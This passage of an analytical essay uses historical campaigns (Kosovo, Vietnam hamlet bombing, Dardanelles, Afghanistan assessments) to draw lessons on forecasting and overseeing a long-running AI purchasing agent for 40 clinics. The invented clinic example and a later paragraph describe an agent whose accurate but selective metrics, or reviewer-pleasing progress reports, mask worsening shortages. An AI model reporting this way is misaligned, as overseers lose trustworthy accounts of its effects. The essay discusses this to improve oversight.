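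*The Conflict Over Kosovo* (Hosmer, 2001), a RAND study for the Air Force, explains both why Milosevic held out and why he surrendered. He had risen to power as the champion of Serb rule in Kosovo, and giving it up without a fight might have ended his own rule. He also expected the bombing to be short and limited. If it went on, he thought NATO's voters would turn against it as civilians died and pilots were lost, and Russia would press for a halt. He expected to benefit from expelling Kosovo's Albanians, because the bombing would then seem to be worsening the crisis it was supposed to prevent. His forces drove some 700,000 refugees into Albania and Macedonia, and NATO's governments became more determined. Milosevic had chosen his actions to produce a particular effect on his enemies' thinking, but he misjudged their thinking about as badly as they had misjudged his.

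Hosmer attributes Milosevic's surrender mainly to NATO's bombing, especially of power stations, bridges and factories. The vast majority of the weapons were used on purely military targets, but the army in Kosovo dispersed, hid its tanks and went on expelling people, and its losses seem to have put little pressure on Milosevic. Serbs were defiant at first, but after about a month they grew tired and frightened, and Milosevic could then safely make concessions that might have driven him from power in March. On 2 June he received terms that Russia had endorsed. He and his colleagues took them as an ultimatum and believed that NATO would demolish the rest of the country's infrastructure if they refused. According to Hosmer, fear of this future bombing was the key reason he accepted.

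Other factors may also have led Milosevic to settle. Russia had supported Serbia until President Yeltsin accepted NATO's main demands. Hosmer thinks a ground invasion probably worried the Serb leaders but seemed a more distant danger. Davis gives it more weight and says the visible preparations for a ground offensive arguably influenced Milosevic's decision. Barry Posen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in the journal International Security that Milosevic's strategy was to split NATO, and that he settled once it was clear the alliance would hold together. Posen also thought the final terms were better for Serbia than those of Rambouillet, so Milosevic may have settled partly because NATO changed its offer.

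These causes affected one another. Moscow apparently changed sides partly because it believed an invasion was coming. Losing Moscow's support made the threat of heavier bombing more believable in Belgrade. The bombing changed Serbian politics, but so did sanctions and an economy already in serious decline. NATO's unity mattered largely because a divided alliance would have stopped bombing. It therefore makes little sense to ask what percentage of the surrender each cause produced. If the settlement of 3 June would have failed without the bombing, and also without the Russian change of sides, then the whole settlement depended on each of them.

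Suppose, to simplify, that there were four possible causes: bombing, the threat of invasion, the loss of Russian support, and pressure at home. One of them may have been enough, or some combination of two, three, or all four may have been necessary. That gives 15 possible explanations, and each predicts what happened in June, because all four causes were present by then. To tell the explanations apart, a historian would need other cases in which some of the causes were present and others absent, such as a Kosovo war in which Russia never withdrew its support.

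By late April, Milosevic had endured a month of fairly restrained bombing while he still had Russian support, and he hadn't given in, so that much bombing was not enough to make him. By June the bombing was heavier and had lasted longer, but the other causes were also growing stronger, so the timing doesn't show whether bombing alone would eventually have been enough.

Hosmer's best evidence is what Milosevic and his associates said about the decision. People often know why they did something, but they also have reasons to make their motives look better. A president who has just given up a province would rather say he was saving his people from massacre than admit his strategy had failed. The Air Force also had an interest in the answer, although a study written to please it would be very unlikely to conclude that most of its bombs achieved little. Hosmer's account may be the most likely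 one, but it is still a judgement about one man's motives.

Davis thought NATO had used its aircraft inefficiently for most of the campaign. He feared that political leaders would copy the campaign anyway, because Milosevic gave in at the end.

### Counting progress in Vietnam

The Vietnam War consisted of thousands of similar actions, which should have made it easier to learn from. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, had his staff record it in unusual detail. Kelly and Kilcullen, in *Chaos versus Predictability*, call his system the most advanced historical example of effects-based operations. It combined field data into measures of effectiveness, which tracked whether actions were moving the war towards its goal. Officials used the results to direct operations meant to "send messages" to North Vietnam. Supporters of effects-based operations would not accept Vietnam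 as an example of their method. According to Davis, their movement began with young Air Force officers who were appalled by how mindlessly the United States had used airpower there.

Many of the numbers the American military tracked in Vietnam measured effort rather than results. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, report that the Air Force preferred to count sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped, while the Army counted enemy dead, days of large-scale operations, ammunition used and the ratio of American to enemy deaths. The body count appeared to measure results, but it mixed dead civilians with dead insurgents, and units exaggerated it. In 1970 the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge that the body count encouraged soldiers to break the rules protecting civilians.

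The United States needed the Viet Cong insurgents to lose more people through death and desertion than they recruited, and even an honestly reported body count could not have shown whether this was happening. If a raid kills ten guerrillas and prompts twelve of their neighbours to join, the body count rises by ten even though the insurgency has grown by two. When heavy firepower failed to end the war, military leaders argued that it was working but that they hadn't used enough of it, and the body count could not have disproved this.

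The Hamlet Evaluation System came closer to measuring actual effects. From 1967, American advisers graded the security of each hamlet from A to E. Two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match actual conditions, so from 1969 the system used the answers to 169 questions instead. One former adviser, David Donovan, later wrote that his colleagues collected the answers in haste and inflated them to show progress. The haste is plausible, but Dell and Querubin point out that scores tended to get worse over the period they studied, which is hard to reconcile with general inflation. The historian Gregory Daddis thought the main failure was that officials relied on summary statistics without asking carefully what the numbers implied about whether a policy worked.

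A grade of D meant that a hamlet was insecure but didn't show the cause. The planners chose insecure hamlets to bomb, so an analyst who compared bombed hamlets with others would have found the bombed ones less secure. The comparison would have looked much the same whether the bombing helped, did harm or did nothing.

### A rounding rule and 12,000 hamlets

Dell and Querubin used the way the grades were calculated to get around this problem. The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it first treated a hamlet as equally likely to belong to any of the five classes, then updated those odds with the answers and converted them into a number between 1 and 5. It rounded each number to the nearest whole number and combined the 19 results into a single grade. Air planners saw the grade but not the numbers used to calculate it.

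In a simplified version with two topics, a hamlet with scores of 4.7 and 4.5 gets two fives and an overall A. A hamlet with 4.7 and 4.49 gets a five and a four, which the rule averages and rounds down to an overall B. The two hamlets are almost identical, but the planners saw an A and a B, and they were more willing to bomb a B. Any later difference between the hamlets is unlikely to come from the 0.01 difference in their scores.

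The unrounded scores had never been printed or saved, so Dell and Querubin had to rebuild them. They found the formulas among uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington, and the answers on computer tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. This gave them about 12,200 hamlets close to a threshold.

In the three months after the grading, the share of months with air or artillery strikes on populated areas nearby was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a threshold than for those just above it. The average was 28 per cent. There was no such gap before the grading, or after the 1969 trial of the system, when the computer worked out the grades but nobody sent them to the planners. This is strong evidence that the grade caused the extra strikes. Dell and Querubin also found no sign that the grade affected where ground troops, naval forces or development teams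 went next, so they could attribute later differences to the bombing.

From then until the American withdrawal, each percentage point increase in the share of months with strikes raised the chance of an active local guerrilla squad by an estimated 1.03 percentage points. Strikes occurred in 26 per cent of months on average, so going from no bombing to average bombing raised that chance by about 27 points. The other estimates follow the same method.

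| Outcome | Average across the hamlets | Estimated change from no bombing to average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Active village guerrilla squad | 38% | +27 points |
| Active Viet Cong political organisation | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| Local government collects taxes systematically | 70% | −25 points |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | −21 points |
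| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |

The bombing strengthened the insurgency and weakened the government it was meant to protect. The increase in guerrilla squads is the strongest evidence, because their members came from the village itself and so the increase can't just reflect fighters moving in from elsewhere. Neighbouring villages didn't become safer, which might have offset the harm. Opinion surveys by South Vietnamese interviewers showed similar results, so it is less likely that the pattern came from how American advisers filled in the forms.

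The bombing also made further bombing seem more necessary. Strikes made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next score and made further strikes more likely. Planners who looked only at the grades would have seen an insecure hamlet that kept needing attention.

The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their direction. The standard error on the guerrilla estimate implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 49 points. The estimates also apply only to hamlets where the grade changed the decision to bomb. Planners with good intelligence about an important target would have bombed it whatever its grade, and those raids may have worked better. Dell and Querubin cite a study of Chechnya in which insurgents attacked less after their villages were shelled, so the result doesn't generalise to all bombardment. It also doesn't show whether the United States would have won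 the war with fewer bombs.

The same study makes a second, weaker comparison. The Marines put small units into villages and ran aid projects in the region they commanded, while the Army relied on firepower in the region next to it. Hamlets just on the Marines' side of the boundary suffered fewer attacks, and their people thought better of the Americans. But the Army and the Marines differed in more than strategy, while hamlets on either side of a rounding threshold were almost identical.

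### Lebanon, 2006

Mattis's main example against EBO was Israel's war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in summer 2006. He quotes a US Army study which found that the doctrine's supporters in the Israeli forces had come to believe that precision air attacks could completely immobilise an enemy, with little or no need for ground troops. He also quotes a complaint that the vocabulary was too complicated for the thousands of officers who had to carry out the doctrine.

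But Mattis grants that Israel performed poorly for "several reasons". Its forces had also neglected combined-arms training, campaign planning and command arrangements. He blames the doctrine for this neglect too, and he may be right, but armies neglect training for many reasons, including other duties and a lack of money. To show that the doctrine caused the poor performance, he would need to know how the same undertrained army would have performed that summer under its old doctrine. His narrower complaint about vocabulary is easier to establish, because officers can report that they didn't understand an order.

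### Who chose the cases

The critics of EBO mostly chose failures. Besides Vietnam, Kelly and Kilcullen discuss the bombing of Germany in the Second World War and the Dardanelles campaign of 1915. Winston Churchill hoped that a naval bombardment of Constantinople would knock Turkey out of the First World War, but the ships never got past the Turkish forts. Kelly and Kilcullen concede that the causes of the failure were largely unconnected with the effects-based part of the plan, so the campaign is poor evidence of how the Turkish cabinet would have reacted to a bombardment. Supporters of EBO chose the 1991 Gulf War and Kosovo, two victories by coalitions so much stronger than their enemies that they might have won with worse planning. The Air Force, which had a side in the dispute, also paid for much of the research on both wars. Dell and Querubin had no part in the dispute, but they didn't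 pick a typical campaign either, because they needed one with a rounding rule and surviving tapes.

A fairer selection would improve the evidence about doctrine, but the hamlets and Milosevic's surrender would still raise different kinds of question. When people repeat similar actions many times, and something close to chance decides who is affected, researchers can sometimes estimate the actions' average effect. That estimate doesn't explain why one particular village turned to the Viet Cong. A single political decision has no comparison group, and its cause usually stays in dispute. More documents from Belgrade could make one explanation of the surrender more likely than another, but they can't show what Milosevic would have done if he had kept Russia's support. The clinics' agent would raise both kinds of question. Its hundreds of orders might make it possible to estimate how concentrating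 purchases affects prices on average, but the shortage in week 15 happened only once and has no comparison group.

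## Judging how far ahead an agent's effects can be predicted

If nobody may be able to establish afterwards what an action did, the best time to question it is beforehand. Advocates of effects-based operations wanted planners to explain why an action should lead to the objective, and Davis wanted them to put odds on the result. A supervisor can combine the two before letting an AI agent act:

1. Write down the chain of events that leads from the action to the goal, with each event as a separate link.
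2. Mark each link as physical (a van arrives), institutional (an office approves a payment) or dependent on someone's choice (a supplier keeps its price).
3. Give each link a probability, assuming that all the links before it have held.
4. List what else the action may cause, including its effects on people outside the chain.
5. For each link, state what observation would show that it has failed.

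The marks show which probability estimates are likely to be least reliable. Most physical links, and many institutional ones, have happened before in similar conditions, so their probabilities can be estimated from records. A choice is harder to estimate because the person may notice the action and respond to it, which makes the system interactively complex rather than closed. But the marks don't show how likely each link is. A wholesaler will almost certainly choose to accept a large order, while an overnight delivery through snow may be doubtful.

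A good starting point for a probability is the base rate, which is how often similar links have held in the past. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes a survey of people who built AI forecasters for a tournament in autumn 2025. Of the 15 top prize-winners, 40 per cent said their systems rigorously calculated base rates, compared with 7 per cent in the bottom half. The survey was small and shows only a correlation, but calculating base rates takes little effort.

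### Six links in 1915

Churchill's plan for the Dardanelles depended on a long causal chain, which Kelly and Kilcullen break into six links in *Chaos versus Predictability*. The Allied fleet had to silence the Turkish forts, pass through the straits and bombard Constantinople. Turkish resolve then had to collapse, the Balkan states had to realign, and Austria-Hungary had to return to its old role in the Balkans, which would have isolated Germany. The fleet's three tasks were mainly physical, while the other three links depended on governments' choices.

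The probability of the whole chain is the product of the six conditional probabilities. If each is 0.9, the plan's chance of success is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. It falls to about 0.26 if each is 0.8, and to about 0.12 if each is 0.7. Few people in 1915 could have said whether the chance of a Turkish collapse was 0.7 or 0.8, yet a difference of that size on every link more than halves the total. The errors partly cancel if a planner overestimates some links and underestimates others, but a planner who overestimates every link by 10 per cent overestimates the plan's chance of success by 77 per cent.

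The links can have different probabilities. If each of the fleet's tasks has a probability of 0.9 and each of the governments' choices has a probability of 0.5, the overall probability is 0.09. Making the fleet's tasks certain would raise it only to 0.125, so on these numbers a planner would learn more by studying the governments than the forts.

In March 1915, mines sank three Allied battleships in a single day, and the Allies then landed troops to take the forts. More than 20,000 Allied soldiers died. Kelly and Kilcullen add that the landings made the Turks increasingly staunch allies of Germany instead of weakening their resolve.

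Multiplying can also make a plan look worse than it is. A fleet strong enough to silence the forts could probably have shelled the city too, so the chance of a successful bombardment was higher once the forts had fallen. A planner who ignores this and multiplies the chances each link had at the outset will get too low a result. A pessimist can also make any plan look unlikely to succeed by dividing it into enough links, since twelve links at 0.8 each give only 0.07. If a planner splits a 0.8 link into two equally likely parts, each part should get about 0.89.

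A chain that fails at a late link can still produce something useful. The fourth link, the collapse of Turkey, would by itself have opened a supply route to Russia. If each link had a 0.8 chance of success, the chance of Turkey collapsing was about 0.41, compared with 0.26 for the full plan succeeding.

### The clinics' order in week 4

In week 4 of the invented 40-clinic example, the agent moves nearly all its orders for one antibiotic to the cheapest supplier. Suppose it proposes to spend the saving on a reserve, so that no clinic runs out of the antibiotic before week 26. A supervisor might write the chain as follows, with invented probabilities.

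| Link | Kind | Probability if the earlier links hold | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivers the larger orders on time | Physical | 0.95 | A delivery is three days late |
| The finance office lets the agent spend the saving on a reserve | Institutional | 0.90 | No approval by week 6 |
| The supplier holds its price until the reserve is complete in week 12 | Choice | 0.60 | A higher quote |
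| Clinic managers leave the reserve alone until they need it | Choice | 0.80 | A stock count falls short of the records |
| Vans get the reserve to any clinic that runs low | Physical | 0.90 | A trial delivery takes more than a day |

The product is about 0.37, which looks like a reason to refuse. But it is only the chance that this one chain holds from end to end, and the clinics could avoid a shortage in other ways. The agent could go back to the rival supplier, or the clinics could lend one another stock. Suppose that buying from the rival would work in 45 per cent of the cases where the reserve fails, and that lending would work in 40 per cent of the cases where both of the others fail. The chance of avoiding a shortage is then

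0.37 + (0.63 × 0.45) + (0.63 × 0.55 × 0.40) ≈ 0.79.

Alternative routes help less if the same event can block all of them. An outbreak could use up the reserve, empty the rival's warehouse and leave the clinics with nothing to lend. If the two fallbacks would work in only 20 and 10 per cent of the cases where they are needed, the total drops to 0.55. The agent's own action can also block a route. The rival may cut its stock after losing the clinics' orders. That cut belongs in the list of side effects, and it also makes the rival less likely to work as a fallback.

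To decide whether the agent should place the order, the supervisor needs the figure for the alternative as well as the 0.79. If splitting the orders evenly between the suppliers would give 0.85, concentrating them makes a shortage more likely.

The signs of failure may be more useful than the total. In the example, the supplier raises its price in week 10, five weeks before three clinics run out. A supervisor who had listed a higher quote as a sign of failure could have asked the rival to rebuild its stock that week, even without predicting the outbreak or the broken van.

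### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Some predictions fail because small differences in the starting conditions grow. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout, typing 0.506 where the machine had used 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two had nothing in common, although the program contained no randomness.

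The forecast horizon is the time until the error grows too large for the forecast to be useful. If the error doubles at regular intervals,

forecast horizon = doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ initial error).

Suppose an estimate of the clinics' demand starts with an error of 1 per cent, the error doubles every two weeks, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 32 per cent. That takes five doublings, or ten weeks. Halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two weeks. To see 20 weeks ahead, the clinics would need an initial error of about 0.03 per cent, 32 times smaller than before. More data can therefore greatly improve next week's forecast while barely improving next season's.

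Averages often stay predictable beyond this horizon. Nobody can say in June whether it will rain in Stockholm on 14 January, but January will almost certainly be colder than June.

People's reactions to an agent's forecasts and actions set a second limit on prediction, and more accurate measurement does little to remove it. If the clinics' agent warns 40 managers that it expects a shortage, they may all order extra stock and cause one. A supplier that sees the same warning may produce more and prevent the shortage, which would make the forecast look wrong even though it was useful. The agent's orders can also change what happens next, as when a supplier raises its price because it has won most of them.

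*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a paper on training language models to forecast, says that there is a limit to how well social systems can be predicted, but that nobody yet knows where it is. The Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), tested how accurately researchers could predict outcomes in one setting. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age 9. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, the household's material hardship and whether it was evicted, and whether the main carer lost a job or took part in job training. They saw the outcomes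 for half of the families and predicted them for the other half.

The organisers scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average for every family. The best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

The teams worked in 2017, and current AI models might find more in the same data. But teams with very different methods made their largest errors on the same families, which suggests that the data lacked whatever made those families unusual. The result concerns individual families, so it doesn't show that the overall eviction rate was hard to predict. The task was easier than an agent's in one respect, because the teams had to predict only what would happen, not how an action would change it.

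### Testing a plan across many scenarios

Because of such limits, Davis recommended relying less on a single best forecast, which he thought could be "misleading and even dangerous". He proposed that analysts instead run a simple model of the plan under a wide range of assumptions to find out where the plan works and where it fails. They can then use detailed models and war games to study the important cases.

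One of Davis's examples is a plan to stop an invading army with long-range strikes alone. The usual models assume brave, motivated invaders, which makes the mission look extremely demanding. Nobody knows what losses would make a particular army stop, so Davis treats that breaking point as a random variable. He also varies the army's spacing and the number of routes it uses. He finds that concentrating the strikes on the head of the column might stop the army much sooner than the baseline strategy and is unlikely to do worse, so a commander can prefer it without knowing the breaking point.

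The clinics' managers could do the same with the week-4 order. The numbers below, again invented, are clinic-days without a critical medicine.

| Scenario | Nearly all orders with one supplier | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Price holds, no outbreak | 20 | 35 |
| Price rises, no outbreak | 90 | 45 |
| Price holds, outbreak | 80 | 60 |
| Price rises, outbreak | 300 | 110 |

If the managers considered only a stable price and no outbreak, they would choose one supplier and expect to save 15 clinic-days. If the price rises and there is an outbreak, the same choice would lose 190 clinic-days. Even if the other two scenarios never occurred, using one supplier would save clinic-days on average only if the chance of the worst scenario were below about 7 per cent. The managers may disagree about whether that chance is 15 or 30 per cent, but either figure is high enough to reject the move.

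Judging whether the odds exceed a threshold, as this method requires, is easier than estimating them exactly. However, the method covers only the scenarios someone thought to include. A computer can run thousands of variations on a price rise, but the simulated supplier will never go bankrupt if no one made that possible in the simulation.

### Whether AI forecasts change the answer

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on precise questions that resolve within months. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

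Metaculus avoids this problem by giving both sides the same new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest round, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a lead far too small to distinguish from chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means that the AI team assigned about 18 per cent less probability to the actual result than the professionals did.

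How well AI systems forecast still depends on the type of question. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covered events up to May 2026, the AI team led by 3.47 points on numerical questions but trailed by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple choice. The samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. On ForecastBench, too, AI systems first matched superforecasters on questions generated from data series such as economic statistics, and only later on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the comparison, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far lean towards short-term topics with plenty of data.

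Forecasters can also copy the current market price on the market questions, because ForecastBench gives it to them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they received. Once he allowed for the number of forecasters tested, none had beaten it. A system that copied the price would have placed near the top, so parity on these questions is weaker evidence of foresight.

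Without news or a price, the results are much worse. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six older models only the wording of 3,000 resolved market questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. On events from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Using the overall share of questions that resolved "yes" as the forecast for every question scored 0.216. Scores varied more between topics than between the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sport. Agents can normally search for news, so these figures understate their forecasting skill, but the figures also show how much of that skill comes from current information.

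### Longer lead times

In *WorldReasoner*, Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) tested how accuracy changes with lead time. They gave models resolved questions and only the articles published before a simulated date. Three models that could search the articles chose the right answer about 62 to 65 per cent of the time in the first third of the period before the result, and about 77 to 80 per cent of the time a day before it.

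*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found the opposite pattern when comparing models with prediction markets. Across 15,000 forecasts on 150 markets, the models competed best early on and worst near the end. The two results are compatible because both the models and the traders know less early on than they will later.

Chi and colleagues also asked models to draw a graph of the events that would lead to the result, which is similar to writing an effect chain. Across six models, accuracy was 68.8 per cent with search alone and 64.4 per cent with search and a graph. The graphs contained only about 10 per cent of the events that later proved most important, though the test was strict: a predicted event had to match the real one in wording and fall within seven days of it. Still, these results are evidence against the claim that writing out a chain makes a forecast more accurate. A better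 reason to write one is that the supervisor can use it to decide what to watch.

A supervisor shouldn't assume that an agent will respond properly when a link fails. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites an earlier test, EvolveCast, in which models revised their forecasts inconsistently and too cautiously in response to new evidence. It is safer to decide in advance how the agent should respond to a late delivery or a higher quote.

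More capable models can do worse at long range. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave 29 models unlabeled case counts from the first 12 weeks of 1,339 measles seasons in American states between 1928 and 1962. The models then forecast a range of possible counts for later weeks. Two weeks ahead, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between capability and accuracy. Sixteen weeks ahead, the correlation was −0.42. The stronger models extended the rising curve further and set the top of their range too high, while most outbreaks peaked and declined. Yes-or-no questions about whether cases would pass a given level didn't reveal the problem.

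Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated epidemics ended by a public-health intervention, but not in series that grew in a straight line before falling. Accelerating growth followed by a sudden break seems to cause the pattern. This matters for agents because people often react to fast growth by trying to stop it. Telling the models that the measles data described a communicable disease nearly removed the problem at 20 weeks, but context didn't help with hyperinflation. Claude Opus 4.6's forecast of Brazilian prices in the late 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stop the rise, but it followed the trend anyway and gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

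### Frequent events and unique chains

An agent's good record on many past predictions supports some links in a chain of predicted effects more than others. If the clinics' agent gives each of 200 deliveries a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, about 180 should do so, and the managers can check. They can't check its estimate of the chance that one supplier will hold its price after winning most of the orders, unless similar suppliers have faced similar decisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly notes that human forecasters' good calibration on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to distant and vague ones.

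Accuracy on single links also doesn't guarantee accuracy on the chain. A forecaster who says 0.8 when the truth is 0.75 is doing well on any one question, but over six links the same error turns a true probability of 0.18 into an estimate of 0.26. The forecaster also has to judge how the links affect one another, and most tournaments score each question separately. AI can therefore improve many of the estimates in a plan while the plan's overall chance of success remains very uncertain.

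### AI in campaign planning

Armies are now considering AI for the kind of planning at issue in the dispute over effects-based operations. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) argue that staffs need it because faster movement, longer-range weapons and more sensors produce more information than people can process, while armies have fewer people. Their proposed system would help at each stage, from studying the ground and the enemy to choosing a plan. But they say that planning depends heavily on predicting what the enemy will do, the same dependence that critics of effects-based operations attacked, and that bad predictions would put the troops at greater risk.

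There is some evidence that AI saves labour. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) cites a report that, with AI, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did fire-support work that had needed many more in the Iraq War. This work involved processing information and choosing targets, so the report doesn't show whether AI can foresee how an enemy government will respond. Park and colleagues acknowledge that public evaluations of complete planning systems remain limited.

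Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, accepts that AI can produce more options faster, but warns that forecasts based on past experience can't show when an enemy will do something unconventional. He retells an old joke in which Pentagon officials in 1967 enter all their numbers into a computer to find out when they will win in Vietnam, and the output is that they won in 1965.

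The objection is strong against a system that recommends one plan based on one forecast. It is weaker against a system that tests each plan against hundreds of enemy responses, as Davis wanted, because a staff can use the results without believing any single forecast. Computing costs less than it did in 2001, which makes this more practical, although the staff still needs a way to generate the range of enemy responses.

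People usually decide whether to trust a system by its past performance. Pfaff points out that this is harder for a system that makes plans than for one that identifies tanks, whose answers can be checked. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation, and more computing won't solve this problem. He proposes judging the whole arrangement of people, data and software by how well it helps a staff understand the situation and adapt. This is sensible, but it leaves the plan itself uncertified.

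AI may also make the enemy's reactions faster. Tyler Fleming, a former intelligence specialist with US Army special forces, argues in Small Wars Journal's *AI Enhanced Risks to Irregular Warfare* (2025) that when opponents compete for a population's support, AI lets messages and responses spread so quickly that indirect effects can build up before anyone corrects them. He offers historical examples but no measurements. If he is right, a staff with better forecasts than its predecessors could still be unable to predict as far ahead as they did, because each week would contain more rounds of action and reaction.

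## Choosing measures and tests for long-running agents

A supervisor who can't foresee an agent's effects has to watch for them, and must first decide what to measure. Armed forces distinguish measures of performance, which track whether an agent or a unit carried out an action as intended, from measures of effectiveness, which track whether the action brought the goal closer.

In the invented example of the 40 clinics, the share of the agent's orders that suppliers fill is a measure of performance, while the number of clinic-days without a critical medicine is a measure of effectiveness. The managers could compare these measures between the two halves of the 26 weeks.

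| | Weeks 1–13 | Weeks 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for cheap, common items | 690 of 700 filled | 1,840 of 1,850 filled |
| Orders for critical medicines | 210 of 300 filled | 100 of 150 filled |
| All orders | 90% filled | 97% filled |
| Clinic-days without a critical medicine | 60 | 140 |

The agent has improved if judged by its orders, and every figure in its report is accurate. Suppliers nearly always have gloves and painkillers, so the agent now splits its purchases of them into many small orders. It puts off ordering scarce medicines, which suppliers often can't deliver. As a result, the clinics received fewer than half as many deliveries of critical medicines and had more than twice as many days without one.

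Measuring both clinic shortages and the share of orders that suppliers fill helps managers judge whether the agent caused a change in shortages. If shortages rise while suppliers leave orders unfilled, the managers should look at the suppliers. If shortages rise although suppliers fill nearly every order, the agent is probably ordering the wrong things. If shortages fall while orders go unfilled, something other than the agent may have kept the clinics stocked.

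### Faults of assessment in Afghanistan

American military manuals explained the difference between the two kinds of measure but said little about how to assess a campaign with them. In *Why Operations Assessments Fail* (2011), Schroden drew on five years of work on assessments in Iraq, Afghanistan and several headquarters. He thought the armed forces should stop assessing operations until they had fixed their manuals and training. Several of the faults he and other critics found can also arise with AI agents.

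One mistake in the Afghan war was to report activity as progress. *The Subprime Strategy Crisis* (Livieratos, 2021) reports that US Special Operations Command publicised 1,000 air assault operations in 2006, the killing or capture of 600 Taliban leaders and 2,000 other fighters in 2010, and the training of nearly 11,000 local police in 2012. Livieratos argues that the numbers of operations and dead fighters had little bearing on strategic success. SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, found the same problem in civilian projects, which counted as successful if they met their targets, whether or not they had contributed to any broader goal. It called this the risk of "doing the wrong thing perfectly". An agent can produce such figures more easily than an army can, because every email it sends and every quote it requests leaves a record.

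Staffs also combined measures in ways that made no sense. Schroden points out that the Army's sample framework averaged numbers with different units, used subjective weights, and treated every action as independent of the others. Downes-Martin, in *Operations Assessment in Afghanistan Is Broken* (2011), found staffs coding answers from 1 to 5 and averaging the codes. He compared this to adding officers' pay grades, which would make a major (grade 4) and a captain (grade 3) together equal to a brigadier general (grade 7).

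The same arithmetic can decide which agent looks better. Suppose a reviewer grades two agents from 1 to 5 on cost and on safety. Agent A gets 5 and 1, an average of 3, and agent B gets 4 and 3, an average of 3.5. The grades only put results in order, so the reviewer could just as well have labelled the top grade 10 instead of 5. Agent A would then average 5.5 and rank above agent B, which would still average 3.5.

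Downes-Martin saw some staffs collect every measure they could think of, "just in case". Others dropped the measures that looked hard to collect, without asking whether they mattered or telling the commander. He thought the second practice had worse consequences. People assessing agents may be tempted to do the same, because software logs are easy to collect, while finding out what a supplier has in its warehouse takes a phone call. After the clinics' agent concentrated its orders in week 4, the logs didn't show the rival supplier's stock, which was one of the most useful things to know.

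Even an accurate number can mean different things in different places. In 2012 Ben Connable of RAND criticised adding up local figures from Vietnam and Afghanistan into national ones. The criticism goes further in a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of his book, *Embracing the Fog of War*. National totals would mislead even if every count were right, because more roadside bombs could be the last effort of a retreating enemy in one hamlet and a sign of newly arrived insurgents in another. Similarly, more emergency orders from a clinic could mean that the agent is spotting shortages sooner, or that its regular orders are failing.

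Assessors often had an interest in what their assessments concluded. One officer told Livieratos that assessments in Afghanistan helped the commander "tell his story" to headquarters and Congress but did not inform the commander himself. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a short history of military assessment, also describes commanders who chose measures to fit their message. An agent that writes its own progress reports may have a similar bias if its training rewarded reports that pleased reviewers. Downes-Martin's remedy was an adversarial process in which a devil's advocate looks for every way things could go wrong. This should help with agents too, provided the critic has evidence from a source other than the agent's report.

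Agents are easier to assess than armies in one respect, because an agent's trajectory records most of what it did. Schroden writes that hardly anyone in Afghanistan collected data on what the coalition's own forces were doing, which made it hard to link their actions to changes around them. An agent's trajectory contains much less about the suppliers and the patients, who appear only when the agent deals with them or looks up data about them.

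Schroden wanted assessors to weigh figures and judgement together in written arguments instead of using coloured charts. He expected writing to force them to think issues through. That is a good reason to ask human staff for a written argument, but it applies less to a language model, which can write a fluent case for either conclusion in seconds. Someone would still have to check the evidence behind the model's argument.

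### Early measures that stand in for late results

Measures of effectiveness often arrive too late to act on. The clinics' managers can't wait until week 26 to find out whether the order in week 4 was a mistake. They might instead use a surrogate, which is an early measure used in place of a later result, such as the number of days' stock the clinics hold in week 8.

A surrogate can replace the late result if two conditions hold:

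1. The action affects the late result only through the surrogate.
2. The link between the surrogate and the late result is stable, so that it is the same now as in the records from which people learned it.

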